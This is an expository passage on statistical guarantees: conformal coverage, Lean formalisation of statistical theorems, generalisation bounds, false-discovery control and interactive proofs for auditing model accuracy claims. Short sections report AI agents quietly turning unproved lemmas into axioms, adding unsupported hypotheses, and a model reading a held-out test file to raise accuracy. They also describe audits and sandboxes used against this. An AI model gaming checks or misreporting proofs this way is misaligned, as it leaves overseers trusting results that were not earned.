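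The limits on rare failures also apply to conformal prediction. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that an error level $\delta$ requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ calibration cases. That is 9 cases for an error level of 10%, 19 for 5%, and almost a billion for one in a billion. With fewer cases, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every diagnosis.

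### Coverage with one calibration set

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new patients. But a hospital will usually calibrate once and then use the same threshold for thousands of patients, so it cares about the coverage of that one threshold, which is the share of all patients whose scores are at most $q$.

If the cases are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, the distribution of this coverage is known exactly. Replace each score by the share of all patients with lower scores. The 99 calibration scores then become 99 independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest of them. This has a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with mean 0.9 and standard deviation

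$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{101}}\approx0.030.$$

The coverage typically lies between 87% and 93%. It falls below 85% for about 6% of calibration sets, and a hospital cannot tell from the calibration data alone whether it has one of these sets. Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92% with 1,000 cases.

A hospital that wants a guarantee about its own threshold can set that threshold higher. With 99 cases, using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage with 97.5% confidence. The 97.5% refers to the draw of the calibration set, and the 90% refers to future patients. Using the largest score gives the $3/n$ rule again, because the chance that its coverage is below $1-p$ is $(1-p)^n$.

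Exchangeability is too weak for these results, as it was for Hoeffding's inequality. If someone draws the 99 calibration records in random order from a drawer of exactly 100, those records determine which one is left over, so the coverage for any one calibration set is either 0 or 1. The 90% is still correct as an average over the possible orders.

### Marginal and conditional coverage

Coverage averaged over all patients is marginal coverage, and it can conceal large differences between them. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions are never right for patients under 25 but are right often enough for everyone else to make up for it. If 5% of the patients are under 25, an overall coverage of 90% is compatible with 0% for them and 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, for the rest. Conditional coverage rules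 this out by requiring

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X=x\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

for every record $x$, where $Y$ is the true outcome and $C(X)$ is the prediction set.

Coverage can also differ between diagnoses. In the hospital's screening programme, a set that always contains only "healthy" has 99% coverage but, like the program that flagged nobody, misses everyone who is sick. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to calibrate each diagnosis separately. The set includes "sick" if its score is at most a threshold computed from sick calibration patients alone, and "healthy" if its score is at most a threshold computed from healthy ones. The rank argument then applies within each diagnosis, so the sets contain the right answer for at least 90% of sick patients as well. However, more sets contain both answers, and the hospital needs enough sick patients to calibrate on. Separate thresholds also work for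 groups of patients that don't overlap, such as age bands.

### Why exact conditional coverage is impossible

Making the groups smaller and smaller cannot give each patient a useful guarantee of their own when records contain continuous measurements, because no exact record is then likely to occur twice. Suppose a method has conditional coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution of the data. Then, whenever no single record has positive probability, the set for any record $x$ contains any given outcome $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however absurd $y$ is. Barber and colleagues credit this theorem to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

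The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* considers a patient's record $x$ and an absurd outcome $y$, such as a fall in blood pressure of a million units. It alters the distribution by replacing each draw with this pair with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Under the altered distribution, a patient with record $x$ has outcome $y$ with certainty, so the method's guarantee requires the set to contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But the $n$ cases in the data include a replaced draw with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, and are otherwise unchanged. Under the original distribution, the set must therefore contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha-n\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, this probability must be at least $1-\alpha$.

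For a numerical outcome like blood pressure, this means that at a 10% error level the prediction set has infinite length at least 90% of the time. A method that ignored the data and returned every possible value 90% of the time, and an empty set the rest of the time, would do just as well. The argument works from any starting distribution of this kind, so a method can't give informative answers on well-behaved data and useless ones only on awkward data. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves the impossibility in a different way, by treating conditional coverage as marginal coverage over a larger family of distributions. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results beyond prediction sets, for estimates of the mean or median outcome given a patient's record.

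A natural compromise is to ignore very small groups and require 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls in a single group of 10%, that group still has 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that essentially no method that meets this requirement gives shorter intervals on average. The requirement is so demanding because it applies to every group of that size, including arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

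### Groups named in advance

A guarantee becomes feasible if someone lists the groups first. Separate thresholds are no longer enough when the groups overlap, as when a patient is both a woman and over 65. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by letting the threshold vary from patient to patient. Each group has its own adjustment, a patient's threshold is the sum of the adjustments for all the groups they belong to, and the method fits all the adjustments together. For i.i.d. data and any finite list $\mathcal G$ containing $|\mathcal G|$ groups, the coverage in each group $G$ satisfies

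$$1-\alpha\le P\big(Y\in C(X)\mid X\in G\big)\le1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}.$$

The lower bound guarantees coverage, and the upper bound limits how much larger than necessary the sets can be. With 20 groups and 9,999 calibration cases, a group that makes up 5% of patients gets between 90% and 94% coverage. With only 999 cases, the upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out very large sets. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly the target coverage, $1-\alpha$, in every group.

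Gibbs and colleagues also show that coverage within a group is a special case of coverage under covariate shift, because looking at one group is like moving to a hospital that sees only that group. Their method handles a class of such shifts at once, whereas earlier weighted versions of conformal prediction handle a single known or estimated shift.

The extra protection can require wider prediction bands for rare groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested the method on predictions of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. The method restored coverage in the high-risk subgroups, but for rare clinical subgroups its bands were 1.68 times as wide as those from ordinary pooled calibration. The paper's alternative achieved similar coverage with bands up to about 35% narrower. Both methods, like multicalibration, require someone to choose the groups. If a patient's outcome is hard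 to predict because of a combination of traits that isn't among those groups, the guarantee doesn't cover that combination.

### Conformal sets inside a safety proof

Conformal prediction can also supply the probabilistic step in an otherwise ordinary proof about a control system. In an example from Lindemann and colleagues, a robot must be within 0.6 units of one location at time 5 and of another at time 15. Its sensors give only noisy readings of the two locations, but its designers have past readings paired with the true locations. The proof goes as follows.

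1. For each past case, take the larger of the two distances between a reading and the true location. Conformal prediction turns these scores into a threshold $C$, such that both sensor errors on a new run are at most $C$ with probability at least 95%.
2. Plan a path that passes within $0.6-C$ of each sensed location at the right time.
3. By the triangle inequality, the robot's distance from a true location is at most its distance from the sensed location plus the sensor error. If both errors are at most $C$, each distance is therefore at most $(0.6-C)+C=0.6$.

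The third step involves no chance and covers every pair of sensor errors up to $C$. Together with the first step, it proves that the robot reaches both locations to the required precision with probability at least 95%. Scoring the larger error matters because two separate 95% guarantees would ensure only a 90% chance that both errors are small. If the sensors are so poor that $C$ exceeds 0.6, no path satisfies the second step and the method gives no guarantee. The survey applies the same approach to more complicated requirements, including some that specify the order and timing of events.

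Lindemann and colleagues checked the first step by repeating the calibration 500 times, each time testing the threshold on one new run. With 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration cases, both sensor errors stayed within the threshold in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of the repetitions, respectively, close to the intended 95%.

The 95% in the combined statement is an average over calibration sets, true locations and sensor readings. The chance of success given today's sensor readings may differ, and a robot that always uses the same threshold may succeed somewhat more or less than 95% of the time. Its designers can raise the threshold, as the hospital did, so that with high confidence over the calibration data, at least 95% of that robot's future runs succeed.

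The proof also assumes that the robot moves exactly as its equations predict and that new sensor errors are exchangeable with the old ones. Lindemann and colleagues mention that errors might grow with the distance between the sensor and the location. If the designers calibrated at close range and the robot takes readings from further away, the errors may exceed $C$ on far more than 5% of runs, even though the triangle inequality still holds.

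## Machine-checked statistical theorems and the assumptions they list

The proof of conformal coverage is short enough to check by hand. But many statistical theorems have long proofs that use phrases such as "under the usual regularity conditions", and readers can't always tell which condition supports which step.

Statisticians often write "by dominated convergence" when they swap a limit and an integral, but a proof assistant such as Lean does not accept that phrase as a proof. Coretto explains that using the theorem in Lean requires a proof that each function in the sequence is measurable (regular enough to integrate), a dominating function with a finite integral, and proofs that this function dominates the sequence and that the sequence converges. Anything the user can't prove has to become a named hypothesis of the new theorem, where readers can see it.

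### Five textbook results

Coretto used AI tools to formalise five undisputed classical results in Lean, to find out which conditions the usual proofs need and at which step. Two of the results are that, as the sample grows, maximum likelihood estimates (the parameter values that make the observed data most probable) approach the truth, and that their errors eventually follow a bell curve.

Coretto counted 32 conditions, excluding three that only Lean's encoding required. The cited sources state 22 of them and leave another 9 implicit. The remaining one concerns a law of large numbers used where it does not apply.

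This happens in the proof about the bell curve. By the law of large numbers, the average of some quantity over $n$ cases approaches its expectation at any fixed parameter value $\theta$. But the proof uses the average at a value computed from the data, which changes as $n$ grows, and convergence at every fixed value doesn't guarantee convergence at a changing one. For example, let $f_n(\theta)$ be 1 if $\theta=1/n$ and 0 otherwise. At any fixed $\theta$, $f_n(\theta)$ is 0 for all large $n$, but $f_n(1/n)$ is always 1.

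The step works if the averages converge uniformly, meaning that the largest error over all values near the true one shrinks to zero, and if the limit is continuous there. This fix is well known, and in the sources Coretto found only a citation that does not justify its step, not a false theorem. Coretto chose the five cases to illustrate such problems, so the counts don't measure how common these problems are in statistics.

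### Models that have seen the data

A similar problem arises when a hospital tests a diagnostic program on the patients used to build it. A program that memorises their records and labels everyone else healthy makes no errors in this test, but it misses every other sick patient.

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the gap between a model's performance on a sample and its performance on new cases, even if the model was fitted to that sample. Write $\hat L_S(h)$ for the average loss of model $h$ on the sample $S$ and $L(h)$ for its expected loss on a new case. A common approach is to bound the largest gap over the whole family $H$ of models that training could produce:

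$$P\Big(\sup_{h\in H}\big|\hat L_S(h)-L(h)\big|\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

If $H$ is finite and losses lie between 0 and 1, one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model and add up the chances of a gap above $\varepsilon$. It then suffices that

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The hospital needed 18,445 patients to estimate one program's error rate to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. It needs 52,984 to do this for 1,000 candidate programs at once. According to *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025), Bagnall and Stewart proved a bound for finite families in Coq (now Rocq) in 2019 and applied it to small neural networks. A larger network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits each has $2^{160{,}000}$ possible settings, for which the formula used for the hospital requires about 555 million patients.

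Some infinite families are much easier. In *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021) used Lean to verify a bound for rules that compare one number with a threshold. In their example, patients have a disease exactly when the level of a protein in their blood is at or below an unknown threshold $t$. A scientist estimates $t$ as $\hat t$, the highest level found in a sick patient. Since $\hat t$ can't exceed $t$, the test errs only on patients with levels between $\hat t$ and $t$.

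Suppose more than a share $\varepsilon$ of patients are sick, since otherwise the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. Take an interval ending at $t$ that contains a share $\varepsilon$ of all patients. If at least one training patient falls in it, so does $\hat t$, and the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that all $n$ training patients miss it is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Therefore, 299 patients are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The $3/n$ rule gives almost the same number, although here the same patients also set the threshold.

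Two standard textbooks give this argument for a two-dimensional version of the problem, but it is flawed because an interval containing exactly a share $\varepsilon$ of patients may not exist. If half of all patients have a level of 3, the other half have a level of 5, and $t=4$, then every interval ending at $t$ contains either half of the patients or none. The theorem covers every distribution, but the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the distribution is continuous. Tassarotti and colleagues repair the proof by choosing the left endpoint so that the interval contains at least a share $\varepsilon$ with the endpoint included and at most $\varepsilon$ without it. They found this the hardest part to formalise. The theorem still assumes that training and future patients are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that a single threshold separates sick from healthy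 patients without exception, which is rarely true of a blood test.

For more flexible families, one can measure how well they fit noise. Give each case $x_k$ in the sample a random sign $\sigma_k$, either +1 or −1, and look for the function in the family $F$ whose outputs match the signs best. The Rademacher complexity is the expected strength of that match:

$$R_n(F)=E\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\sigma_k f(x_k)\Big|\Big].$$

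If every output lies between $-b$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample average of every function in the family is within

$$2R_n(F)+b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

of its expectation. Taking the functions to be the models' losses gives a generalisation bound. Sonoda and colleagues proved this in Lean in two main steps:

1. Compare the sample with an imaginary second sample. Because all the cases are i.i.d., swapping a case with its counterpart changes no probabilities, so one can attach random signs to the differences. This bounds the expected largest gap by $2R_n(F)$.
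2. Replacing one case changes the largest gap by at most $2b/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, then shows that the gap is unlikely to exceed its expectation by much.

They also calculated the complexity of some simple families. For scores that are weighted sums of a patient's measurements, the complexity is at most $1/\sqrt n$ if the vector of measurements and the vector of weights each have length at most 1. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the average of every such score is within 0.045 of its expectation, regardless of how many measurements each patient has.

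The theorem's named hypotheses include bounded outputs and measurability, but not independence. Sonoda and colleagues define a sample as $n$ separate draws from one distribution, so independence holds by construction. Someone who reads only the hypotheses will miss this assumption, which is probably the least safe one in a hospital. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) presents a Lean library of about 30,000 lines, written with an AI agent in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. The library's error bounds for regression assume independent, normally distributed noise, which is likewise part of the definition of the regression model. The definitions therefore need as much scrutiny as the list of hypotheses.

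### A false-discovery theorem and its four hypotheses

A programmer can also use a theorem's hypotheses to work out what a program must guarantee. Suppose an automated research system tests 2,000 ideas, of which 200 work. For each idea it computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the idea had no effect. It reports a discovery when the p-value is at most 0.05. If it detects 64% of the real effects, it will report about 128 true discoveries and 90 false ones (5% of 1,800), so about 41% of its discoveries will be false.

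The false discovery rate is $E[V/\max(R,1)]$, where $R$ is the number of reported discoveries and $V$ the number of false ones. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a program around LORD, an existing method for controlling this rate when hypotheses arrive one at a time. LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. Its threshold for the $t$-th test is

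$$\alpha_t=\gamma_tW_0+(\alpha-W_0)\sum_{j:\,\tau_j<t}\gamma_{t-\tau_j},$$

where $\alpha$ is the target rate, $W_0$ is the starting budget, $\tau_1,\tau_2,\dots$ are the times of the discoveries so far, and the $\gamma$s are fixed weights that add up to 1. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $W_0=0.005$, the first threshold is 0.00027. If the first test yields a discovery, the second threshold rises to 0.00247. A p-value of 0.048 would pass the usual 0.05 threshold but fails this one.

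The Lean proof starts with a single test of an idea that has no effect. Given everything that happened earlier, the test's p-value is at or below its threshold $\alpha_t$ with probability exactly $\alpha_t$. The expected number of false discoveries therefore equals the expected sum of the thresholds used to test such ideas, and the budget limits that sum. The proof needs four assumptions.

| Hypothesis | How the program meets it | Support |
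|---|---|---|
| If there is no effect, the p-value is at or below any $x$ between 0 and 1 with probability $x$ | It always uses the same permutation test | Experiment |
| Each threshold depends only on earlier results | The function that computes the threshold receives nothing else | Program structure |
| If there is no effect, the p-value is independent of earlier results | Each idea gets its own held-out cases | Program structure |
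| The thresholds stay within the budget | It computes them from LORD's formula | A proof for real numbers and another for floating-point numbers |

The permutation test compares the errors of an old and a new model on the same held-out cases. If neither model is better, swapping their errors on any case would give an equally likely result. The test therefore makes such swaps at random, repeats this many times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. In 4,000 simulated trials with no effect, it reported an effect 4.9% of the time at the 5% level. The t-test that Sargsyan previously used reported one 37% of the time, because it treated overlapping subsets of the data as independent. In a case study on wine data, that t-test produced three discoveries with p-values below 0.0001, while the permutation test produced none. LORD can't prevent such errors, because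 it takes the p-values as given.

Strictly speaking, the Lean theorem doesn't cover the permutation test. With finitely many cases, the test can produce only finitely many p-values, so it guarantees a probability of at most $x$, not exactly $x$. The published pen-and-paper theorem allows this, but Sargsyan has not yet extended the Lean proof to this case.

Each idea needs its own held-out cases because the AI proposes it after seeing the earlier results. If the AI reused the same cases, later p-values would depend on those results. Splitting the held-out data among $m$ ideas leaves each with only about $1/m$ of it. If the same patient appeared in several rows, the program's structure alone would not guarantee the assumption of independence.

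The AI must not be able to read the held-out cases either. Sargsyan told a language model where the file containing them was and asked it to maximise accuracy using any data it could find. Every working program it wrote read the file. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in a sandbox that didn't contain the file, none could read it. The main system does not yet use this sandbox.

LORD's formula implies the budget hypothesis when computed with real numbers, but computers round their results. Sargsyan found an example in which the computed threshold exceeds the remaining budget by about $5.6\times10^{-17}$. The excess is far too small to matter in practice, but it shows that the result for real numbers doesn't automatically hold for the program. A second proof, in the verification language SPARK, rules out any such excess for up to 10,000 tests if the weights leave a small part of the starting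 budget unspent. The settings in the experiments left at least eight times the required amount unspent. No machine-checked proof connects the Lean and SPARK results.

In 100 simulated runs with 2,000 ideas each, LORD had a false discovery rate of 1.1%, below the 5% target, while the fixed threshold had a rate of 41%. But LORD found only 29% of the real effects, compared with 64% for the fixed threshold. The simulation drew p-values for ineffective ideas from the distribution that the first hypothesis requires, so these results provide no evidence for that hypothesis.

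The program runs LORD with thresholds that rise after discoveries, and for this version Lean proves only a weaker bound, $E[V]\le\alpha E[\max(R,1)]$. Suppose half of all research campaigns report a single discovery, which is false, and the other half report 99, all true. The expected number of false discoveries is 0.5 out of an expected 50, or 1%, but the false discovery rate is 50%. The Lean proofs bound the false discovery rate itself only under extra conditions, such as thresholds that do not depend on earlier discoveries. Without those conditions, that bound still depends on the pen-and-paper proof.

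### Declaring a test's requirements

Most analysts use standard tests from a library, and their most common mistakes are using the wrong test or misreporting the result. Kawamoto, Kobayashi and Suenaga (2024) present *StatWhy*, a tool that makes programmers state each test's requirements. For a t-test of whether a population's mean differs from some value, the programmer must declare, among other things, that the data come from a normally distributed population and that no other test was run before it. StatWhy then tries to prove that the declarations cover everything the test requires. If a requirement is missing, the proof fails and the programmer can see which one.

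StatWhy also keeps a record of the tests in a program. Suppose an analyst tests the same claim on two datasets, gets p-values of 0.04 and 0.30, and reports only the smaller one. It rejects this report because the combined p-value can be as high as their sum, 0.34. Without such a correction, two independent tests of an effect that doesn't exist would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 almost 10% of the time.

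StatWhy checks that the analyst has declared a test's requirements, but not that the requirements are true. For example, the lengths of hospital stays don't follow a normal distribution, because most stays are short and a few are very long. If the analyst declares that they do, StatWhy still accepts the program. Kawamoto and colleagues accept this limit because nobody can prove a property of an unknown population mathematically, and they leave the judgement to the analyst. StatWhy also can't detect earlier tests that the analyst ran in another program, so it relies on the analyst's declaration that there were none.

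StatWhy also assumes that the library's tests are programmed correctly. That isn't always safe. *Great expectations* (Saul, 2025) cites studies in which commercial statistics packages gave different results for identical analyses. Still, a written assumption is useful because a colleague who knows the data can object to it.

### Formal statements that differ from the intended claim

Paulson's worry that a theorem may be misstated applies to statistics too. Coretto's first version of an error bound for the LASSO, a regression method that can handle more variables than cases, needed the probability of a certain failure to be at most $c/p$, where $p$ is the number of variables. The formal statement said only that some constant $c$ makes this true for given data dimensions, which is always the case because choosing $c=p$ makes the bound 1. The file compiled, and Coretto noticed the problem only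 on rereading the statement. The corrected version fixes the constant in advance.

A paper's prose can also misstate the theorem that was proved. In print, Tassarotti and colleagues state that $\ln\delta/\ln(1-\varepsilon)-1$ examples are enough, one fewer than the proof needs. For an error rate of at most 50% with 75% confidence, this formula gives one patient. If protein levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 1, a threshold learned from one patient meets that error rate only half the time. In the Lean code, a vector with index $n$ holds $n+1$ examples, which probably explains the missing example.

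Unproved axioms are another weak point. StatLean, a statistics library for Lean, declares 44 axioms, most of them standard results that its contributors have not proved there. Coretto prefers to make an unproved result a named hypothesis of each theorem that uses it. An axiom looks just like a proved theorem in the proofs that use it, although Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on. A false axiom is worse, because it can make false statements provable. Saul's library for the proof assistant Agda requires numbers that obey the usual laws of arithmetic. Anyone using floating-point numbers has to postulate those laws, even though rounding can make $(a+b)+c$ differ from $a+(b+c)$.

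AI agents add to these risks when they can't finish a proof. Tan and Syrgkanis use agents to produce new results on causal inference. Coretto reports that one of their agents turned difficult lemmas into axioms, and that a model changed a hypothesis so that the code no longer proved the paper's claim. Lean accepted both changes. Zhang and colleagues found three false target statements in their own project. The agents had reviewed these statements several times and kept trying to prove them until a person constructed counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now recommend rechecking a statement when repeated attempts to prove it fail.

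An agent that can't prove a step can add it to the theorem's hypotheses, which Wei, Zheng and colleagues call "hypothesis laundering" in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026). An agent can also hide the step in a definition. In their project, agents added four unsupported hypotheses to drafts of one theorem, and the file still compiled without any unproved steps or extra axioms.

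An audit caught these additions. An auditing agent must justify each hypothesis and each part of a definition with a supporting passage in the textbook or a specific technical need in Lean, and "implicit in book" is not an acceptable reason on its own. If it finds neither, the agents try to remove the assumption, and if the assumption seems necessary, they ask a person. The audit also checks that all the hypotheses can be true together, since a theorem with contradictory hypotheses never applies. People also reviewed the results because the auditor is an AI model.

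One theorem in the finished Lean library has two hypotheses that are missing from the textbook's printed statement. The textbook introduces them at the start of its proof, where it restricts the loss functions and estimators to certain kinds.

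## Proving a statistical claim to someone who distrusts the model's owner

A statistical theorem can turn test results into a guarantee, but the guarantee assumes the results are accurate, and the person reporting them may have a financial reason to misstate them. Suppose a company says that its model reads lung scans with 95% accuracy. To check this to within one percentage point by Hoeffding's inequality, a hospital would again need 18,445 cases and would have to pay specialists to diagnose each one. The company could pay the specialists instead, but then the hospital would have to trust the company's figures.

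A cryptographic proof that the company ran its training program exactly as described wouldn't show that the model is good. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020) that the training data may have been skewed, and that even flawless training on good data can produce a poor model.

An interactive proof addresses the result itself. A prover (here the company) tries to convince a verifier (the hospital) of a claim by answering questions that it can't fully predict. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

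- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with small probability, however dishonest it is and however much computing power it has.

### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its kind

Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller asking $1 million for a model with 80% accuracy. Whether that is good depends on what other models could achieve on the same task. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore defined PAC verification (for "probably approximately correct"), which compares a model with a fixed class $H$ of alternatives. Write $L(h)$ for the error rate of model $h$. Whatever the prover does, the verifier must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, either reject or end up with a model that satisfies

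$$L(h)\le\inf_{h'\in H}L(h')+\varepsilon.$$

An honest prover must be able to get such a model accepted with the same probability.

The verifier can easily estimate $L(h)$ from a sample. The error rate of the best model in the class is much harder to estimate, because nobody may have found that model. An error rate of 15% could be excellent or dreadful by comparison. (If some model in the class is known to be almost never wrong, the difficulty disappears, since the verifier only has to check that $L(h)$ is low.)

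A company can help prove that its model is close to the best in a class by showing that every model in the class makes many errors. Suppose each model calls a patient sick when a blood marker is at or above some threshold. The company shows that 10% of patients are sick with a level below 4, and another 10% are healthy with a level of 6 or more. A threshold of 4 or higher misses everyone in the first group, and a threshold below 4 wrongly flags everyone in the second. Every model therefore errs on at least 10% of patients, so one with a 12% error rate is within two percentage points of the best. A hospital checking the claim needs only enough patients to confirm these three percentages.

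Learning from a more flexible class of models takes more data. A common measure of flexibility is the class's VC dimension $d$, the largest number of cases that its models can label in every possible way. Learning a good model takes a number of samples proportional to $d$. For a class that strings together $d$ thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues' verifier needs only about $\sqrt d$ samples, but it guarantees only that the model's error rate is at most twice the best error rate plus $\varepsilon$. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) removes the factor of two for a similar class and proves that a verifier for any class needs at least about $\sqrt d$ samples. With $d=10{,}000$ and ignoring constants, checking can therefore take 100 samples instead of 10,000. For some classes, including one that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, checking takes about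 as many samples as learning.

Some learning methods need correct labels for inputs of their own choosing. A verifier that has only random examples can ask the prover for those labels and hide among the requests some cases whose labels it already knows, so that a prover that lies risks getting caught. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improved on the early protocols. If the best rule may use only $k$ of $n$ yes-or-no inputs, the paper's verifier needs on the order of $2^k$ random examples, however large $n$ is. But these protocols assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely and that the prover can get the correct label for any of them. Hospitals can't use these protocols for diagnoses, because some requests would describe patients who don't exist, and nobody can look up their diagnoses.

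A company with many customers would also prefer not to repeat the conversation with each one. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) show how it can publish a single certificate instead. They consider training methods that use a series of population averages, where the choice of each average depends on the values of the earlier ones. The certificate is the list of these values. A hospital reruns the method with them and checks each one against its own patients' data.

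The published answers determine all the questions before the hospital looks at its data, so it can treat them like a list of candidate programs chosen in advance. Estimating 10,000 averages between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 takes about 64,500 patients, only 3.5 times as many as estimating one. The number of samples needed grows like $\log k$ for checking $k$ answers and roughly like $\sqrt k$ for finding them. The hospital saves data but little computing time, since it has to rerun the method. If the answers pass the check, the model is as valid for the hospital's patients as if the hospital had run the method on them, even if the company used different patients. If the two populations differ too much, the check fails and the hospital gets no guarantee.

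### Auditing an accuracy figure

The hospital may only want to know whether the 95% is true. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, give a protocol for such claims. Suppose the hospital wants to accept if the true error rate is within 1 percentage point of the claimed 5%, and to reject if it is more than 3 points away. The difference between these limits is the tolerance gap, $g=0.02$. For error rates in between, either verdict will do. The simplest version has four steps:

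1. The hospital draws $m$ fresh scans at random from its patients and sends them to the company.
2. The company runs the model on all of them, has its specialists establish the diagnoses, and sends back the total number of errors and a list of the scans that the model got wrong.
3. The hospital rejects the claim if the reported error rate is more than 2 points away from 5%.
4. Otherwise the hospital picks some of the scans at random and has its own specialists establish the diagnoses. It rejects the claim if any result differs from the company's list.

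Suppose the true error rate is above 8%. With

$$m=\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{g^2},$$

the error rate in the sample is within half a point of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$, which puts it above 7.5%. To pass the third step, the company has to report at most 7%, so it must misreport at least one scan in 200. It has to commit to its list before it knows which scans the hospital will check, so each check has at least a 1 in 200 chance of exposing it. After 598 checks, its chance of escaping is below 5%. Taking $\delta=0.05$ as well, the company gets away with the false claim at most 10% of the time.

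Ignoring constants, the hospital labels $1/g=50$ scans instead of $1/g^2=2{,}500$, but must still draw 2,500. With the constants included, it labels 598 scans instead of the 18,445 it would need on its own, but draws 73,778. This is worthwhile if scans are plentiful and specialists are expensive. The hospital must also be willing to send all those scans to the company, and the company must not change the model afterwards.

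The protocol can also check calibration. To confirm that 30% of patients given a 30% forecast are sick, the hospital audits the share of all patients who get that forecast and the share who both get it and are sick. If only 5% of patients get the forecast, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the second share moves the estimated rate by 2 percentage points. The gap must then be about 0.001, which requires roughly 1,000 labels and a million scans, unless the hospital can sample patients with that forecast directly.

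### Why the hospital still needs fresh scans

The hospital needs fresh scans no matter how well it questions the company. Suppose the true error rate is 10%, but the company behaves as an honest company would if the rate were 6%. The hospital learns nothing about the error rate from the company's replies beyond what its own scans show. Telling the two rates apart from those scans takes a number of fresh scans that grows like $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the gap between the rates, no matter how many questions the hospital asks or how many scans it labels.

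Couteau and colleagues' lower bound is

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)(1-4\delta)^2}{2g^2},$$

where both error rates lie between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.06$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is only 46 scans, so the theorem is far from showing that the hospital needs 73,778. What it does show is that halving the gap quadruples the minimum.

The exception is when the company says its model never errs. The $3/n$ rule then applies, and the hospital needs only 150 scans without an error to rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence.

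Synthetic data offer a way around the lower bound. Suppose both sides have a program that turns any random number into an artificial scan. The hospital can then refer to a scan by its number and generate only the scans it wants to check, about 50 instead of 2,500 (again ignoring constants). If the numbers come from a public lottery held after the company has fixed its model, the company can evaluate one set of scans and any number of hospitals can check the results.

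The guarantee then concerns only the artificial scans. Let $\tau$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the artificial and real distributions give to the same event. The error rates on artificial and real scans differ by at most $\tau$, so if $\tau$ is 0.03, an error rate of at most 8% on artificial scans means at most 11% on real ones. For a group that makes up a share $\beta$ of the artificial patients, the bound on the difference is $2\tau/(\beta-\tau)$. With $\beta=0.1$ and the same $\tau$, that is 86 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. The protocol doesn't establish $\tau$, and finding it may take a lot of real data.

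### When the specialists disagree

The four-step protocol assumes that both sides' specialists would give every scan the same diagnosis. If they disagree on 1% of scans, the hospital will almost certainly find a disagreement in 598 checks and reject an honest company.

Couteau and colleagues solve this by tolerating some disagreements. The company reports only its total, then divides it into totals for the two halves of the sample. The hospital picks a half at random, and the company divides that half's total in the same way. They continue until one scan is left, which the hospital labels. If the original total is wrong by 2% of the sample, the company's answer for the last scan will be wrong at least 2% of the time, however it divides the totals. The hospital repeats the procedure many times and accepts if the company's answers for the last scans differ from its own labels at most $g/2$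 of the time, here 1%.

If the specialists disagree on a share $\kappa$ of scans, an honest company can look worse by $\kappa$ and a dishonest one better by $\kappa$. The usable gap shrinks to $g-2\kappa$, so $\kappa$ has to be below 1% in this example. At 0.5%, the hospital needs about 200 labels and 10,000 scans instead of 50 and 2,500. If the specialists disagree on 4% of scans, $g$ has to exceed 8 points, and a company that claims 95% accuracy might pass with 87%. The protocol also assumes the limit on disagreement without checking it, and this assumption seems demanding for diagnoses that depend on judgement.

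### Models that prove each answer

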